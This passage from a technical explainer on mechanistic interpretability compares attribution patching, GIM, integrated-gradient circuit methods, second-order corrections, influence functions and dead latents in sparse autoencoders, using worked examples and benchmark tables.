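A token k adds to this gradient only if it has a noticeable weight and its gₖ differs from gⱼ. If all the tokens with noticeable weights have the same effect on the output, the gradient for every score is close to zero.

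Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0]. Let M be the head's output, which makes the gradients for the weights equal to the values. Then

dM/da₁ = 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0.

The gradient for a₂ is also zero, by symmetry, and the gradient for a₃ is zero because s₃ is zero. Yet the output of 1 comes entirely from the first two tokens.

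If we remove the first score, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only if we remove both scores. Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) stays at 1 if we set one input to 0, and drops to 0 if we set both to 0.

In this example, zero is also the correct answer for each score on its own, so actually patching the first key would find no effect either. AtP\*'s softmax correction gives (−0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 0, and GradDrop doesn't help because everything happens inside one layer. More accurate estimates of single changes therefore can't reveal that these tokens matter.

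Patching a query is different, because one query affects several scores. Suppose the scores are 8, 8 and 0, with the same values as before, and a new query lowers the first two scores to −2. The output falls from nearly 1 to 0.21, but the gradient predicts a change of only −0.002. Actual patching would find this effect, and so does AtP\*, because it recomputes all the attention weights together.

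### How often self-repair happens

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models from three families, using texts for tasks such as question answering and fact checking. They started with the most important 1% of attention weights, measured by size times gradient. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the gradients for those weights were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of their mean.

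Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many cases they checked, because a text of several hundred tokens produces a separate set of attention weights for each token in every head. They also say that they chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of examples.

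A second test shows more directly that these cases matter. The researchers found that removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but makes three changes to the backward pass. The first, temperature-adjusted softmax gradients, addresses self-repair. It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax before calculating the gradient. This evens out the attention weights, so tokens with small weights and different values count for more.

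With scores of 8, 8 and 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.009, and the gradient for the first score rises from 0.00008 to 0.0045. The estimated effect of lowering the first two scores by 10 each is then −0.09, which is over 50 times the ordinary estimate but still far from the true change of −0.79. In tests on real models, the adjusted gradients matched the effect of removing two scores together more closely than ordinary gradients did.

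GIM's second change is to treat the divisor in layer normalization as a constant in the backward pass. Layer normalization divides a token's list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. If one component's contribution shrinks, this division can make all the others larger and partly hide the reduction.

The third change corrects double counting when a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose x = 3, the query is 4x and the key is 5x, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient with respect to x is 120, so setting x to 0 is estimated to lower the product by 120 × 3 = 360, twice the true drop. GIM halves the gradient at such products. Edin and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because a component may affect only one of the two quantities. If x affected only the query, the ordinary gradient would give the correct 180 and GIM would give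 90.

To see which changes matter, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used GIM to score the tokens of a text, then measured how much the output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens (a larger fall is better) or the lowest-scoring ones (a smaller fall is better). The averages over six datasets and five models were:

| Version | Highest-scoring tokens replaced | Lowest-scoring tokens replaced |
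|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The correction for self-repair made little difference on average, while the other two changes made a large one, so GIM's strong overall results are weak evidence that attention self-repair is a major source of error. These results are for input tokens, though Edin and colleagues expect them to carry over to components inside the model.

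### Results on a circuit benchmark

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the rest with their values from another prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A result of 0 means none remains, and 1 means the preference is as strong as in the full model. The main score averages these results over circuits of many sizes.

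| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GIM | 2.13 |
| Integrated gradients along a path of inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.56 |
| Integrated gradients along a path of activations (EAP-IG-activations) | 1.30 |
| Attribution patching on connections (EAP) | 0.93 |
| Random ranking | 0.27 |

GIM beat both kinds of integrated gradients on all 11 combinations of model and task. Scores can exceed 1 because some connections make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. A high score therefore shows that a method finds helpful connections well, but the circuit may not reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

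On the benchmark's second measure, the average distance from 1, GIM only matched integrated gradients. This measure ignores whether a connection's score is positive or negative, so it gives no credit for telling helpful connections from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that this ability could explain GIM's lead on the main score. They also object that the second measure penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful connections.

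Three of the combinations also have results for actually patching every connection, one at a time. In GPT-2, individual patching scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24 on a task about names. In Qwen-2.5, individual patching scored 1.21 to GIM's 2.02 on the same task, and 0.85 to GIM's 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. The benchmark replaces many connections at once, which gives an advantage to methods that take combined effects into account. Better estimates of single changes can't explain GIM's large lead in Qwen-2.5, because individual patching has no estimation error.

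### One change or several?

Edin and colleagues argue that whether a gradient-based score should estimate the joint effect of several changes depends on the causal question. It should estimate the joint effect if a change would affect several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect if the change would affect only one of them.

It is often hard to know which case applies, because a change in an early layer can reach later attention scores by many routes, and the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say it may fail for some inputs, models and kinds of change.

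A method can be good at one of these goals and poor at the other. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of patching one component at a time and found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on nearly every task. GIM's treatment of layer normalization may be part of the reason. In a toy model containing only the normalization step, Kramár and colleagues found that holding the divisor fixed usually helps when a patch greatly changes the direction of the token's list of numbers, but mostly hurts when the patch is small. Most patches of single components are small relative to the whole list. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee a circuit that works when many components change together.

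The effect of a single change is the right measure for someone who wants to know what editing one head will do, even if that effect is zero because another head would compensate. The same zero is misleading for someone deciding which parts of the model to leave out of an explanation. In the example with two interchangeable tokens, each token scores zero, so the explanation would leave out both tokens and therefore everything that produced the output.

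Actual patching can also measure joint effects, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. To narrow the search within attention heads, an analyst could first look for tokens with large weights and similar gradients, as Edin and colleagues did, and then remove those tokens together.

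## Flat metrics and corrections beyond the first derivative

In the failures so far, something inside the network or at its output was flat: a ReLU was off, a softmax was saturated, or two paths cancelled. The metric an analyst chooses can also be flat, even if nothing in the network is off or saturated.

### Measuring distance from the starting point

An analyst can judge a patch by how much it changes the model's probabilities for the next token. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

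D = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where p holds the original probabilities and q the probabilities after the patch. It works for any task, whereas a logit difference requires the analyst to name two competing answers.

A metric that measures how far a patch moves the model's output from the original is at its minimum of zero before the patch, so its gradient with respect to every component is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, list this as a limitation of edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components. They avoided it by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

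Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, so their logits differ by 0. A patch raises the difference to 1, and the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269. The KL divergence is now

0.5 log(0.5/0.731) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.269) = 0.120,

but the first-order estimate is 0. The second derivative does register the change. It equals p(1 − p) = 0.25 at the start, which gives an estimate of ½ × 0.25 × 1² = 0.125.

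*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that a full network's own curvature does not affect this second-order estimate, because the slope of D with respect to the logits is zero at the start. An analyst can use gradients to predict how much each logit changes, then take half the variance of those changes, weighted by p. In the example, the changes are 1 and 0 with equal weight, so the variance is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.125.

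The second-order estimate still fails when the model is confident. If a patch moves the logit difference from 5 to −5, the model switches from one answer to the other and D is 4.93. But p(1 − p) is only 0.0066 before the patch, so the estimate is 0.33.

Another option is to start from the corrupted prompt, patch in activations from the clean one, and measure the distance to the clean output. The distance is then no longer at its minimum at the starting point. In the first example, the slope at a difference of 1 is 0.231, so the estimated effect of moving back to 0 is −0.231, about twice the true −0.120. However, this method tests whether restoring a component brings the behaviour back, rather than whether damaging it alters the behaviour.

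(Absolute values cause a similar problem. The function |M(a + d) − M(a)| has a corner at d = 0, where PyTorch's convention gives a slope of 0. It's safer to estimate the signed change first and take its absolute value afterwards, as Syed and colleagues do.)

### Well-fitted examples in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were missing. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too much computation, so many researchers use influence functions. The score of training example zᵢ for an output f on a query z is

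∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where L is the training loss, H is the matrix of its second derivatives averaged over the training set, and all derivatives are with respect to the weights. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), most earlier work uses the loss on the query as f.

Using the loss as the output makes the scores small for any query the model answers confidently. With two classes, the loss gradient is only 1 − p times the size of the logit gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the raw logit as the output instead. If removing some examples lowers a logit from 6.9 to 5.9, the loss rises by only 0.0017, while the logit-based measure changes by 1.

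For one query and one model, this change multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so it can't alter their order. It matters when someone compares or averages scores across queries or models. TRAK predicted the results of retraining on random subsets as accurately as a method that trains thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. But Park and colleagues measured that accuracy with a rank correlation for each query, so the change of output probably explains little of the result.

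The other gradient in the formula, ∇L(zᵢ), is also close to zero if the model fits the training example well, and changing f doesn't help. Suppose only one training example has a certain feature, so the feature's weight w affects only that example, whose logit is w. Training minimizes the loss plus a small penalty, 0.0005w², and ends at w = 5.2, where p is 0.995. Without the example, the penalty would shrink w to 0, so the example's true effect on its logit is 5.2.

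| Estimate of the example's effect on its own logit | Result |
|---|---|
| Product of the two gradients, without H | 0.005 |
| Influence function | 0.84 |
| One Newton step | 5.2 |

The influence function does much better than the gradients alone because H is small in this direction, so dividing by it enlarges the score. The Newton step also removes the example's own contribution to H. This leaves only the penalty, which is quadratic, so the step is exact here. Park and colleagues extend the Newton formula for logistic regression to neural networks by approximating the networks with simpler models. In real networks, H is a source of error. *Under the Influence* points out that the theory assumes a true minimum with upward curvature in every direction, a condition that trained networks rarely satisfy.

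Another remedy is to use gradients from earlier in training. At w = 0 the model hasn't learned the example yet, and the loss gradient is 0.5, about a hundred times larger than at the end. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a method that works backwards through the training run and adds up each example's influence over all the steps. The method requires the training procedure to be smooth enough.

### Averaging over blended prompts

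For circuits, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also take gradients away from the starting point. Their method, EAP-IG, applies the idea of integrated gradients to EAP. It blends the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) of the clean prompt, x, and the corrupted prompt, x′. The score for a connection from component u to component v is

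(u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m,

where u and u′ are the sending component's outputs on the two prompts, L is the negative of the task measure, or a KL divergence, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient at the receiving component's input. They use m = 5.

With a KL divergence, the gradient is zero at the last of the five points, the clean prompt, but the other four points contribute. If the logit difference in the two-token example falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path, averaging the five slopes gives an estimate of 0.097, compared with a true effect of 0.120.

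Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they corrupt everything outside the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had included many attention heads with no incoming connections, and removing these heads left the circuits with 100 or 200 connections empty. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to an essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer.

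Better estimates of single patches don't fully explain the improvement. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's total estimation error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and that its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with actual patching. But its scores correlated more strongly with the true effects, and it was generally better at finding the top 50 or so connections, which matter far more for building a circuit than the order of thousands of irrelevant ones. EAP-IG and its KL version are still standard baselines, for example in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

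### A path that adapts to the model

Many of the steps along a straight path can fall in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) plotted the gradient for a connection in GPT-2 small and found it close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. A path with five steps therefore has few useful ones.

Their alternative builds the path as it goes:

1. Start at the clean activation.
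2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
3. Calculate the gradient g of that distance with respect to the activation, and move by −g/‖g‖, which is a step of length 1 in the direction that reduces the distance fastest.
4. Repeat for five steps, then average the gradients of L at the points along the way and multiply by the difference between the two activations.

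The table gives the results for circuits that keep 2.5% of the connections. In the name task, a sentence introduces two people and breaks off just as one of them hands something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. In the greater-than task, it must give an end year later than the start year.

| Method | Faithfulness, name task | Faithfulness, greater-than task | Time, name task |
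|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

The gain on the name task is large, but both path methods used five steps, which gave EAP-GP almost five times as much computing time. Adding steps didn't reliably improve EAP-GP, and using more than five sometimes made its circuits worse. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted activation.

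The rule also lacks some of the guarantees of ordinary integrated gradients. Every step has length 1 however far apart the clean and corrupted activations are, so the path may not end at the corrupted one. The path also has no direction if the output is exactly flat around the clean activation, because it follows the gradient g, which is zero there.

### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang stay with the original patch and ask what attribution patching leaves out. A Taylor expansion splits the true effect into three parts:

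M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder,

where H now holds the second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second is the curvature along the direction of the patch. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the way, the remainder is no larger than L₃‖d‖³/6.

For an activation with 1,000 entries, H has a million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hd. Software can compute Hd without building H by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with d, and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, this Hessian-vector correction took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

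If d is large, the remainder can be larger than the correction. The multi-step version therefore divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The bound on each step's remainder shrinks by a factor of K³ and there are K steps, so the bound on the total shrinks by a factor of K².

For example, the saturated attention head from the previous section has an attention weight of σ(score), and a patch changes the score by 10.

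| | Score from 8 to −2 | Score from −2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True change in the weight | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| First-order estimate | −0.003 | 1.05 |
| With the second derivative | −0.02 | 5.05 |
| Five steps, with second derivatives | −0.95 | 0.92 |

The one-step correction hardly helps when starting from the flat region, because the curvature there is tiny too. In the other direction, the first-order estimate was already reasonable, and the correction makes it much worse because it extends the steep upward curve at −2 all the way to 8. Five steps work well in both directions.

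### Gains and a failure in real models

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with actual patching of attention heads in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five heads with the largest true effects on each task and divided the average error by the range of the true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
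| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |

In Llama, five steps removed 82% of the error, but in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled it. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches too large for a second-order expansion, and they recommend at least three steps in such cases.

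On the factual tasks, the error stayed high with every method tried. Curvature may not be the whole reason. Integrated gradients along a single head's patch should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia's name task the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Most of the remaining error on that task seems to come from something other than curvature.

The one-step correction partly fixed a false negative in GPT-2. A head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.77, which makes it the seventh most important of 144. Attribution patching gave it a score of 0.17 and ranked it 27th, low enough for many analyses to leave it out. The correction raised its score to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

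Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the network after the patched component, not the component's own nonlinear function. They tested this with a local correction, ½f″(z)d², where f is the unit's activation function, and the error rose above 750%. But the formula as written omits the factor dM/da. By the chain rule, a unit's own curvature affects M through f″(z) × dM/da, so the failure of f″(z) alone is weak evidence for their conclusion.

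Their own measurements of individual units in feed-forward layers suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, patching pre-activations gave a median error of 35%, and patching activations gave 4%. The figures for Pythia-2.8B were almost the same. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the error for these units must come from the unit's activation function. Patching the activation avoids this error without second derivatives.

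### Deciding which estimates to trust

Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the correction with the original estimate:

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |∇M · d|.

A value well below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is sound. At around 1 or more, curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. The misranked head in GPT-2 had a score of 1.32. In the attention example above, R is 5.0 for the patch from 8 to −2 and 3.8 for the reverse, so the score flags both, though only the first estimate was badly wrong.

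On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct, which is acceptable for a screening test. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

They suggest saving computation by applying the correction only to flagged components. But the numerator of the score R is the correction, so calculating the score already includes calculating the correction. Flagging saves computation only if the next step needs more computation than the correction, as a multi-step correction or an actual patch does. With a KL divergence measured from the clean output, flagging saves nothing even then, because the first-order estimate is zero for every component and so every component is flagged.

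The total compute also depends on handling many components together. For one head, five steps take ten backward passes, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes computing one Hessian-vector product for all the components at once and reading off each one's share. In general, such a product also includes interactions between components. Suppose M = a₁a₂, with both activations at 1 and both patches adding 1. Patching a₁ alone raises M by exactly 1, and the plain gradient estimate is also 1. The joint product adds a correction of 0.5 for a₁ because it includes the effect of changing both activations together.

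### Why GIM does worse here and better on circuits

GIM changes the backward pass to account for parts of the network that compensate for one another. Zhang and Wang tested it by this measure on 13 tasks, and its error was larger than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of them. In Llama-3.1-8B on factual prompts, attribution patching found 46% of the five most important heads and GIM found 24%. However, GIM leads on the circuit benchmark described in the previous section.

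That benchmark replaces many connections at once, which favours estimates of joint effects. If either of two heads is enough on its own, patching just one has no effect. A score of 0.5 for each head is then wrong by 0.5 as an estimate of the effect of a single patch, but it keeps both heads in the circuit.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. Zhang and Wang tested their multi-step method on six combinations of model and task. In five of them, it beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. But on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, its main score was 1.33, compared with the 2.47 that Edin and colleagues reported for GIM.

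GIM isn't always worse on single components. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, its error for attention heads was 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching and 1.0% for the one-step correction. This comparison wasn't limited to the five strongest heads, so GIM's disadvantage may be concentrated in the heads with the largest effects, the ones people most want to find.

### Why no expansion can see past a ReLU's corner

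Adding third, fourth and higher derivatives would not solve the problem for a ReLU. The functions f(z) = ReLU(z) and g(z) = 0 are identical for every z below 0, so at z = −2 they have the same value and the same derivatives, all zero. But f(3) = 3 and g(3) = 0. Any method that uses only the value and derivatives at −2 must predict the same output at z = 3 for both functions, so it is wrong by at least 1.5 for one of them.

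The same argument covers whole ReLU networks. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough change to the input doesn't switch any unit on or off. Within that region the network is affine, so its second and higher derivatives are zero and a Taylor expansion of any order equals the first-order estimate. This assumes that the output is a raw logit and that the network has no softmax or normalization. With those included, higher derivatives can be nonzero, but they still contain no information about a unit that is off. The Hessian-vector correction therefore adds nothing for an off ReLU, and R can't flag the error unless the first-order estimate is exactly zero.

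Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function, which fits the GELU and SiLU units in the models they tested. But smoothness doesn't guarantee that higher-order terms improve the estimate. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around z = 8 converges only for changes smaller than about 8.6. The patch from 8 to −2 is a change of 10, so adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

Taking gradients at several points along the path can account for a ReLU unit switching on. If the unit's input moves from −2 to 3 in five equal steps, the steps start at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The estimated change in output is 2, and the true change is 3. With K steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, not 1/K², because it all comes from the step in which the unit switches on. If that is the last step, the estimate is still zero.

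Evaluating M at the end of the patch, a + d, is activation patching, and a few such measurements can improve the estimates for other components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patched a small sample of units, shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and then patched the units with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same total number of patches only on the units with the largest estimates.

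But the shift is the same for every unmeasured unit, so it doesn't change their order. With 256 measurements for a layer of 14,336 units, an important unit whose estimate is zero gets an exact measurement only if it happens to be in the sample.

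## Inactive features in sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The methods so far score a model's own units and attention heads. Because many units respond to several unrelated things, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activations with a few active latents from a large dictionary. Ideally each latent stands for one concept. But latents also pass through a ReLU or a similar function, so they can be dead too.

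### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, the sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x from one layer of the model and processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder gives each latent i a pre-activation, zᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ. Here wᵢ is the latent's list of weights, cᵢ is its own bias, and b is a bias that all the latents share.
2. A selection step turns zᵢ into the latent's activation, fᵢ. A ReLU keeps every positive zᵢ. A top-k rule keeps only the k largest positive ones and sets the others to zero.
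3. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the general training loss as the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on using many latents, and sometimes an auxiliary loss that encourages every latent to fire. Top-k versions don't need the penalty.

Write e for the error x − x̂, and let sᵢ be 1 if latent i passes the selection step and 0 if it doesn't. The gradients of the squared error for the latent's weights and direction are

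−2(e · dᵢ) × sᵢ × (x − b) and −2fᵢ × e.

Both gradients are zero when the latent is off, because sᵢ and fᵢ are then zero. Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 5, 3, 2 and −1, and k is 2. The third latent is off even though its pre-activation is positive, because only the top two stay on. If e · d₃ is 1.5 and d₃ has length 1, setting f₃ to 1.5 would lower the squared error by 2.25, but no gradient reaches the latent's weights. A latent that is off for every input never gets a training signal from the reconstruction error. The top-k routing between experts in some language models blocks gradients in the same way.

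Unlike a dead unit deep inside a network, a dead latent gets its inputs from a model whose weights are fixed, so it can revive only if the shared bias or the other latents change.

### Latents that start out dead

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with the same design on a range of models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

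Simon and colleagues expected to find that unusual activations disrupted training. Instead, most of the dead latents had been dead before the first training step. Write μ for the average of x over all inputs. Both biases start at zero, so a latent's pre-activation splits into a constant and a part that varies with the input:

zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ).

Suppose one entry of x is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds a nearly constant −10 to its pre-activation. The contributions from the other entries are too small to offset this, so the latent never fires. With a weight of +0.01, the constant is +10 and the latent fires on every input.

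To measure how severe this is, Simon and colleagues use γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. For randomly chosen weights and roughly normal activations, they derive the share of latents that start with a negative pre-activation on every input in a sample:

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below the given value. C depends only on the size of the sample and is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. With a top-k rule, a latent also has to rank among the k highest on at least one input, which raises the share to about Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) for a dictionary of n latents. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formulas give:

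| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The values in the first column can't exceed 50%, because only about half of random weight vectors point away from the mean. On AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, 98% of the latents were dead at the start.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start of training was 0.82 when "dead" meant never rising above zero and 0.89 when it meant never making the top k. Simon and colleagues did not fit anything to the data, so this is good evidence for their explanation. But a rank correlation only shows that layers with higher γ tend to have a larger share of dead latents, and the result covers only the shares before training.

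Training revives some dead latents. In experiments on artificial data with γ = 20, latents that were inactive only because they ranked too low revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents above them shrank. Those with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as the shared bias b approached μ, which cancels the constant. When Simon and colleagues held b fixed, none of them revived. The bias learns slowly when the mean is large, because living latents then receive large inputs and can represent the mean after small changes to their weights, which leaves little error to update the bias. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after two million steps.

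### Directions that are too similar

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes inactive features to the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder with a penalty on its activations is trained to produce, in one step, the best sparse description of its input x. If some dictionary directions are very similar, a tiny change in x can change which latents belong in that description. The bound on this sensitivity contains the factor 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the active directions. For two directions of length 1, λ is 1 if they are perpendicular and 0.05 if their dot product is 0.95, so the factor rises from 1 to 20.

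A single layer of weights followed by a ReLU can't reproduce such abrupt changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the encoder instead leaves some latents with negative pre-activations, where they stay because the ReLU's slope is zero. If they are right, more varied training data would not solve the problem.

They tested this on artificial data built from 1,024 known directions, 16 of them active at a time. Every design worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated, but when they shared a large common component, over 95% of the top-k design's latents were inactive at typical settings. Their alternative, which adds a squared penalty to limit the sensitivity and adjusts the ordinary penalty separately for each latent, still left about 41% inactive.

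The comparison is somewhat unfair to top-k autoencoders, because Chaudhry and colleagues ran every design without the auxiliary losses that people normally use with top-k. The common component may also have given the data a large mean. If all 16 active directions had a strength of 1, γ would be about 12, and the earlier formula would predict that about 96% of 1,024 latents start out dead with k = 16. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations unless the strengths averaged close to zero.

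### Reviving dead latents

*Resampling* periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. *Ghost gradients*, a kind of surrogate gradient, send a training signal through a reconstruction made from the dead latents, even though those latents add nothing to the real output. The auxiliary loss AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active latents.

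AuxK applies a ReLU before it builds its reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. AuxK mainly helps latents whose pre-activations are positive but rank too low to be selected. Simon and colleagues found that it also keeps some of these pre-activations from falling below zero while the other latents adjust, but it doesn't make the shared bias learn faster.

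Starting b at the centre of the activations is a more direct remedy for a large mean, since it removes the constant wᵢ · μ before training begins. The table compares these remedies and includes results from *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), which trained autoencoders on the Gemini embedding model's representations of medical texts.

| Activations | Remedy | Dead without it | Dead with it |
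|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, layer 24, after training (Simon and colleagues) | AuxK | about 75% | about 25% |
| ESM3, layer 24, after training (Simon and colleagues) | Centring | about 75% | near 0% |
| AlphaFold3, before training (Simon and colleagues) | Centring | 98% | under 5% |
| Gemini, k = 64 (Bouchacourt and Brison) | Auxiliary loss | 2,713 of 9,216 | 38 of 9,216 |
| Gemini, k = 128 (Bouchacourt and Brison) | Auxiliary loss | 1,296 of 9,216 | 184 of 9,216 |

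Bouchacourt and Brison had already centred the activations, so a large mean is unlikely to explain their 2,713 dead latents. The number fell to 374 when they raised k to 256, which suggests that most of these latents had simply ranked too low. That is the case an auxiliary loss handles best. (The figure of 38 is an average over only three training runs, with a 95% margin of 116.)

Even with centring, 73% of the latents for the genomic model Evo1 were dead at the start of training, and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in Evo1's activations contain 99% of the variation, so only latents aligned with those four can reach the top k. Rescaling the activations as well, so that they varied equally in every direction, left no latents dead at the start.

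Fewer dead latents don't always make a better dictionary. Centring helped on ESM3, where a dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary four times the size captured 73. But a different rescaling cut ESM3's dead latents to about 20% and captured fewer concepts than no remedy. In the medical study, the auxiliary loss never improved document retrieval, and it made retrieval worse in three of ten tests on unfamiliar collections. In one of those tests, the score fell from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100. A revived latent may duplicate its neighbours or fit noise, so counting live latents is a poor substitute for checking what they represent.

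### Dead or just rare

A latent that doesn't fire in one sample may fire in a larger one, as with the units of the underlying models. In the formula for latents that never rise above zero, C grows from 4.26 to 5.61 if the sample grows from 100,000 inputs to 100 million. At γ = 5, the predicted share of dead latents then drops from 20% to 13%, so about a third of the latents that looked dead would fire in the larger sample.

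Simon and colleagues found that the formula slightly overestimates the number of dead latents in some layers. The formula assumes normally distributed activations, but real activations sometimes contain more extreme values, which occasionally switch on a latent that the formula counts as dead.

Latents that fire can still go unexamined. Bouchacourt and Brison described what a latent responds to only if it fired on at least five passages and five queries, and they scored only those with a suitable test text. For one autoencoder with 3,072 latents, this left 2,379. About 170 of the others were dead, so roughly 500 latents fired but got no score.

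### What an attribution graph includes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features combine to produce its output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses for its language models. The features in this version come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers instead of reproducing its own input.

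To make the graph, Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt and hold the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the values they take on it. Features then affect one another linearly, except for the threshold each feature has to pass to switch on. The graph has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The edge from feature s to a later feature or output t has the strength

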